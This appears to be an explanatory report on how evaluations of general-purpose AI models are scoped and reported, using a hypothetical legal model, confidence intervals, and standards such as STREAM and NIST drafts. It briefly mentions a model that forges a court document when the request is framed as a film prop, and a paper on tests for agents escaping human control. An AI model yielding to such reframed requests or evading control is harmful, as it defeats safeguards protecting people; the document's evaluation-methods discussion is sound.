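REFORMS has authors justify that no test data leaked into training. M may also have trained on its test questions, since the question bank was online, but outsiders usually can't inspect a company's training data to check. Evaluators can avoid the problem by keeping their questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that does this, initially for models that handle images as well as text.

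### Items that need translation

Population, setting and outcome limit a claim about a general-purpose model as much as a claim about an eye test, but an evaluator has to look for these limits in different places.

| Clinical term | Counterpart for a general-purpose model | In the test of M |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The tasks, and the people who would set them | Questions from one bank for law students; no lawyer or client took part |
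| Setting | Prompts, tools, budget and human help | One standard prompt, no internet search, one attempt per question, nobody checking |
| Outcome | The scorer, and what its score stands for | Agreement with an answer key, which stands for knowledge of the law |

*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* provides a useful template for defining the population, in which an evaluation measures the amount of a concept in a population of instances. The company measured the share of correct answers to a bank of questions. Its headline is about expertise in the research lawyers do, so both the concept and the population have changed.

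The setting can greatly affect the result, and evaluators can change it far more easily than a hospital can change its staff. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects at the index's release and 15.8% in later tests. The newer models also had stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The rise therefore reflects both, and someone using the newest model without the scaffolding might see a smaller improvement. DECIDE-AI already defines an AI system as the algorithm plus its supporting software and hardware, which suits agents well.

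When reporting the outcome, evaluators have to explain how they scored the answers. A scorer that looks for exact wording will reject correct answers worded differently. A second language model can recognise these answers, but it may share the first model's mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to name the grading model, describe any changes to it and say whether they compared its grades with those of people or other automatic graders.

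It is harder to establish what a score measures. Researchers can check a radiology model's findings against biopsy results, but they have no comparable reference for "reasoning". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges how well existing tests support claims about AI agents escaping human control. It omits one standard check, whether a test agrees with an established measure of the same thing, because no such measure exists. Without one, an evaluator can still report exactly what the model did, but should be more careful about naming the ability behind it.

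### Items without a counterpart

Much of the clinical approach to scope depends on the intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to compare a test with, and a description such as "helping with legal work" is as vague as "supporting clinicians".

Evaluators can partly solve this by stating the intended use of the evaluation rather than of the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to state the intent of the evaluation and the contexts of use they want it to inform. A buyer can also define the use. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own objectives. A law firm might use it to test M on memos its lawyers had already written. Many small firms would not have the time or staff for this,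 however, so they would still depend on the developer's account of what M can do.

There is also no sampling frame for "tasks". A clinic has a register of patients, but nobody has a list of all legal tasks, and people could not easily agree on what counts as one, since drafting a contract might be one task or fifty. The statement "M can do 80% of legal tasks" therefore has no definite meaning until someone lists the tasks and decides how to weight them. Evaluators can build a narrower frame, such as every request that one firm's lawyers received in March, and a random sample from it would support a claim about that firm's requests.

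Evaluations of general-purpose models would also lack the outside checks that journal editors and device regulators provide in medicine. An editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors supply a missing detail, but a company publishes its own model report. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write these reports under tight commercial deadlines. Even in medicine, compulsory checklists achieved little unless an expert compared them with the manuscript, so a voluntary checklist that nobody checks would probably achieve less.

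Governments do have some influence. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. But that classification applies to the whole model, whereas a device regulator authorises a product for a stated use.

Unlike most clinical authors, developers may also have a good reason to leave out details. A full description of a test about biological weapons could help someone make such a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body in the report. The same body could also do some of an editor's work by comparing the developer's conclusion with the full evidence.

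### "Can", "usually does" and "cannot"

It takes different evidence to show that a model can do something, that it usually does it, and that it cannot or will not do it. Clinical studies mostly concern how often a system is right, so their checklists suit the second kind of claim better than the other two.

One success is enough to show that a model can write a sound legal argument, provided that experts check the argument, the model did not copy it from its training data and no person supplied the difficult step. The evaluator doesn't need a representative sample. But users also need to know how many attempts it took. If the model succeeds in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A company that made ten attempts would probably have a success to report, but a lawyer who tried once would have an 80% chance of failure.

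A claim that a model **usually does** something needs a defined set of tasks, a fair sample of them, repeated attempts and an uncertainty interval. An average can hide how consistent a model is. Suppose model M scores 80% because it always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. A law firm could learn which tasks to give it. If M instead has an 80% chance of success on every task, lawyers would have to check all its work. Repeating each task five times would distinguish the two cases, since M would succeed all five times on 80% of tasks in the first case and on only about 33% (0.8⁵) in the second. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents research on the reliability of AI agents as directly relevant to guidance on benchmarks.

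A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of a model report often cannot tell whether a low score is due to the model's limits, poor elicitation (the effort to get its best performance) or safeguards that made it refuse. More attempts help only to a degree. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%, but a 3% rate could produce 30,000 successes in a million attempts. The 3% bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test, and someone with better prompts or tools may do better.

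To say that a model "will not" do something is to make a claim about its behaviour. A model may be able to forge a court document and decline every plain request to do so, but comply when a user describes the forgery as a film prop. The population for this claim is the situations the model will encounter, including those people create to make it misbehave. An evaluator who tried 200 plain requests can report that the model refused all 200, but not that it refuses to forge documents in general.

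Negative claims also reverse the usual incentive. Clinical researchers look better if their system scores highly, and most of the research on spin concerns exaggerated benefits. A company testing whether its model could help make a weapon looks better if the score is low, and careless or half-hearted testing would lower it. A full account of the prompts, tools and safeguards is therefore more important for such tests than for ordinary benchmarks.

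Under STREAM, developers state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Some tests can do only one of these. For example, a model that fails an easy biology quiz despite a serious effort to get its best performance probably can't guide an expert through a difficult experiment, but passing the quiz is very little evidence that it can.

### What 80% on 500 questions supports

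The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

For M, p is 0.8 and n is 500. The square root is about 0.018, so the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%, or 3.5 percentage points either way. If the company drew the 500 questions at random from the bank, this is a reasonable range for M's accuracy on the whole bank.

In a February 2026 report on statistical methods, AI 800-3, NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which concerns the wider set of similar questions they represent. The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from variation between runs, because the questions are fixed. The interval of 3.5 points is for generalised accuracy. NIST also applied a more elaborate method, a statistical model that also estimates how difficult each question is, to 22 language models on three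 popular benchmarks. This method often gives more precise results than simpler calculations.

The simple formula assumes that each question provides separate information. Suppose the 500 questions include five about each court case. If M misreads a case, it may get all five wrong. If answers about the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens by a factor of √3, to about 6 points either way. The company would need to report the number of cases, 100, as well as the number of questions.

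Neither interval covers other kinds of work. Legal research involves finding relevant cases, noticing that a later judgment overturned one of them and telling a client that the law is unclear. The test included none of these tasks, so they could not affect the width of either interval. More questions from the same bank would still not test them.

The company could replace its headline with "M correctly answers 80% of multiple-choice questions from a law students' question bank". Underneath, it might write: "Version 3.1 answered 400 of 500 randomly chosen questions correctly in November 2026 (95% interval 76.5% to 83.5%), with one attempt each and no internet access. The questions have been online since 2023, so the model may have seen them in training. We did not compare it with lawyers or test it on legal research."

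*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on the effects of giving people access to AI, includes sentences for authors to adapt and others to avoid. For example, authors should not write "AI causes improvement in X" without specifying what the participants received, which effect the researchers estimated and over what period. The clinical guidelines offer little help with wording.

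### Two models that tied on an index

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tests how well benchmark results predict performance on Epoch AI's own work. Six models attempted tasks from the group's ordinary work, and people graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but on Epoch's tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

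A manager who read only the index might have considered the two models interchangeable, but they were not interchangeable for Epoch's work. An overall score can hide differences between types of task, as it did for the previous versions of these models. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

The 17-point difference needs its own limits, because it comes from one small research organisation that wrote the tasks and set the standard. An earlier round of the study, in October, used 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. With 11 tasks, a 50-point difference on one moves the average by 4.5 points. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 65% in that round, so their similar positions on the index had been a good guide to their results. The November result is therefore good evidence that models with similar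 index scores can differ widely on particular work, but much weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general.

The percentages are also easy to misread. In the October round, a score of 65% meant that a model's work met 65% of the items on the graders' list. Hong and colleagues explain that the model still failed the task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it. The score does not mean that the models could do 65% of the job, since they may have met the easier items and missed the harder ones. In November, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

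Hong and colleagues also disclose that they removed a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This makes sense for a test of what models still can't do, but it leaves tasks that are harder than Epoch's work as a whole. Using the average to estimate how much of that work AI could take over would therefore give too low a figure.

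### Reporting standards for model evaluations

Several groups have proposed standards for evaluating general-purpose models, and McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as a precedent for theirs. The proposals differ in how much they require of the conclusion.

| Proposal | Status | What it covers | What it requires of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Version 1, August 2025 | Reports on chemical and biological benchmarks | A link to the evidence, and what would prove it wrong |
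| AI 800-2 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*) | Draft, January 2026 | Automated benchmarks for language models | Qualified claims |
| Practices for automated evaluations (NAAIMES (2026)) | Published July 2026 | Running automated evaluations | Nothing, since interpretation is outside its scope |
| Claim-centred framework (Salaudeen and colleagues) | Published May 2025 | Any evaluation | Evidence that grows with the breadth of the claim |

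STREAM is the closest to a clinical checklist. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and provide a three-page template for developers. Like TRIPOD+AI, STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not of the underlying test. It also avoids the problem of the missing intended use by having developers describe a threat model, meaning who might misuse the system and how. Readers can then compare the test with that misuse, much as they would compare a diagnostic study with its intended patients.

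STREAM's items on interpretation go further than most clinical ones. Developers should state their overall conclusion and connect it to the results. They should say what would show the conclusion to be false, and whether they decided this before testing. They should also predict how models will perform in the near future, report notable disagreements about the results, and state how much time they had to interpret the results before release.

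Researchers can also use STREAM to grade reports. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Tom Reed and two colleagues apply it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so they can serve as a baseline for later ones.

NIST's draft covers far more subjects than STREAM but only one type of test, the benchmark. It includes guidance on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals and avoiding overgeneralised claims. The guidance is voluntary. NIST accepted comments until the end of March 2026 and does not seem to have published a final version by December.

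NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also evaluates models itself. Its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese language model, has a section on scope near the beginning and an appendix on how CAISI ran the tests. The report lists CAISI's evaluations and the developer's self-reported results as separate sources, which helps readers decide how much to trust each figure.

### Starting from the claim

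A report that meets all of these standards may still leave readers unsure what they can conclude from it. Salaudeen and colleagues address this by starting from the claim. In their approach, evaluators first ask whether the claim concerns a criterion, which they can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot. "Accuracy on questions from this textbook" is a criterion, and "mathematical reasoning" is a construct. They then ask whether they measured what the claim is about. If not, they need evidence for each step from the measurement to the claim.

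Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with GPQA, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and three claims that people might base on it:

- AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three subjects. This is close to what the benchmark measures. Evaluators mainly need to show that the questions cover the subjects well, and that the result holds for other tests of the same kind.
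- AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields. The claim now includes other fields and questions without answer options, so evaluators need evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on those.
- AI systems have general reasoning abilities that extend beyond human specialisms. This is a claim about a construct. Evaluators would have to show that the scores rise and fall with other measures of reasoning, and that they do not simply reflect something else, such as memory.

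The framework is useful to readers because they can start from a score someone else has published. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* instead starts from the concept and works towards a measurement, which is better suited to designing a new test. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an imperfect test can still support a narrower claim. M's score of 80% is poor evidence of expertise in legal research but fairly good evidence of how well M answers law students' questions.

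Evidence for each of two steps in an argument may not support the whole argument. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines what justifies joining a claim about a benchmark to a claim about using the model in practice. Correlations show why joining the claims requires its own evidence. If test scores have a correlation of 0.7 with reasoning, and reasoning has a correlation of 0.7 with performance at work, the correlation between test scores and performance at work can still be about zero. The company would therefore do better to compare M's test scores directly with the quality of its legal research than to infer reasoning from the scores and legal research quality from reasoning.

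Salaudeen and colleagues write that no single checklist can settle whether a claim is valid. Two evaluators could apply their framework carefully and still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. A reporting checklist is easier to enforce because an outsider can check, for example, whether a report includes the version number. The two work well together if evaluators first write down the claim and then report the details readers need to judge it.

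### Whether guidelines can keep up

Collins and colleagues took about five years to produce TRIPOD+AI, but AI companies release new models every few weeks. A guideline for general-purpose models that took as long could be obsolete by the time it was published.

This objection is weaker for the items that carry over unchanged. A version number, a date, a count of excluded runs and a confidence interval will still be useful for next year's models. Rapid change makes them more useful, because readers need to know which model a result describes. The 2.5% from the first tests on the Remote Labor Index is still correct for the agents of that time, and became misleading only when people quoted it without a date as the share of freelance work that AI can do.

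The objection is much stronger for items about how to run a test. Models increasingly work as agents that use tools over long periods, and guidance on testing them has not kept up. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations from its July 2026 document, although it says many of the document's practices apply to them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also excludes agent testing from its review of recommended practices, because the field has only recently begun to develop practices for it.

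Developers of guidelines can work faster if they seek consensus among fewer people. McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM as a numbered version that they intend to update, and limited it to one kind of benchmark in one area of risk. But 23 experts may miss problems that a larger survey, such as CHART's, would find, and frequent updates make it harder to track whether reporting has improved. A reasonable compromise, structured like TRIPOD-LLM, would be a short core list that rarely changes and separate lists, updated more often, for particular kinds of test. The core would cover the version, dates, sample, exclusions, uncertainty and claim.

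A short core would also be easier to enforce. *Evaluation Cards* draws 730 recommendations from 52 studies, and a company under time pressure is unlikely to follow them all.

### Whether narrow wording hides broad ability

Another objection is that careful wording could lead readers to assume too little about a general-purpose model. Clinical models are built for one task, so it is sensible to assume that they can do nothing else. A language model that answers law questions well can probably also summarise a contract and explain a judgment, although nobody tested it on either. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that techniques which raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to improve performance on new, practical tasks. If every report said only "500 questions from one bank", officials and employers might underestimate what these models can do, which for dangerous capabilities would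 be more harmful than overestimating it.

This is a good argument against reporting only the narrow result, but authors can scope a claim and still say what they expect. The company could report the 80%, then write that it expects M to do well on other legal questions with a clear answer, and explain why. It could add that it has no evidence about research for clients. Readers would know which part was measured and which was a forecast, and other researchers could test the forecast. Developers can already do this under STREAM's items on overall conclusions and near-term predictions.

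How far a forecast can reasonably extend beyond the tested tasks also depends on the type of claim. If a model has once designed a working attack on a computer network, a security team should assume that it can attack similar networks, even though one success is a poor basis for estimating how often it would succeed. The team should conclude very little from a single failure. An employer deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised should instead treat success on untested tasks as unproven until someone has checked.
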